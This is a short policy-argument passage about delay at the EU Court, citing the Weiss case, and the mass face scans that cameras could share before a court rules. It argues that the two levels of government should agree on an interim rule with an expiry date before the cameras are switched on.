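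Courts are slow. The EU Court took about seventeen months to answer the German judges' questions in *Weiss*, while the central banks went on buying bonds. In that time, a hundred cameras each scanning 5,000 faces a day would make more than 250 million scans. Without an interim rule, the system could share all of them before any court decided whether the union had the power to ask. An interim rule could instead let the town withhold them all for just as long. The two levels therefore need to agree on the rule before anyone switches the cameras on, and it should have an expiry date so that neither side gains by delay.
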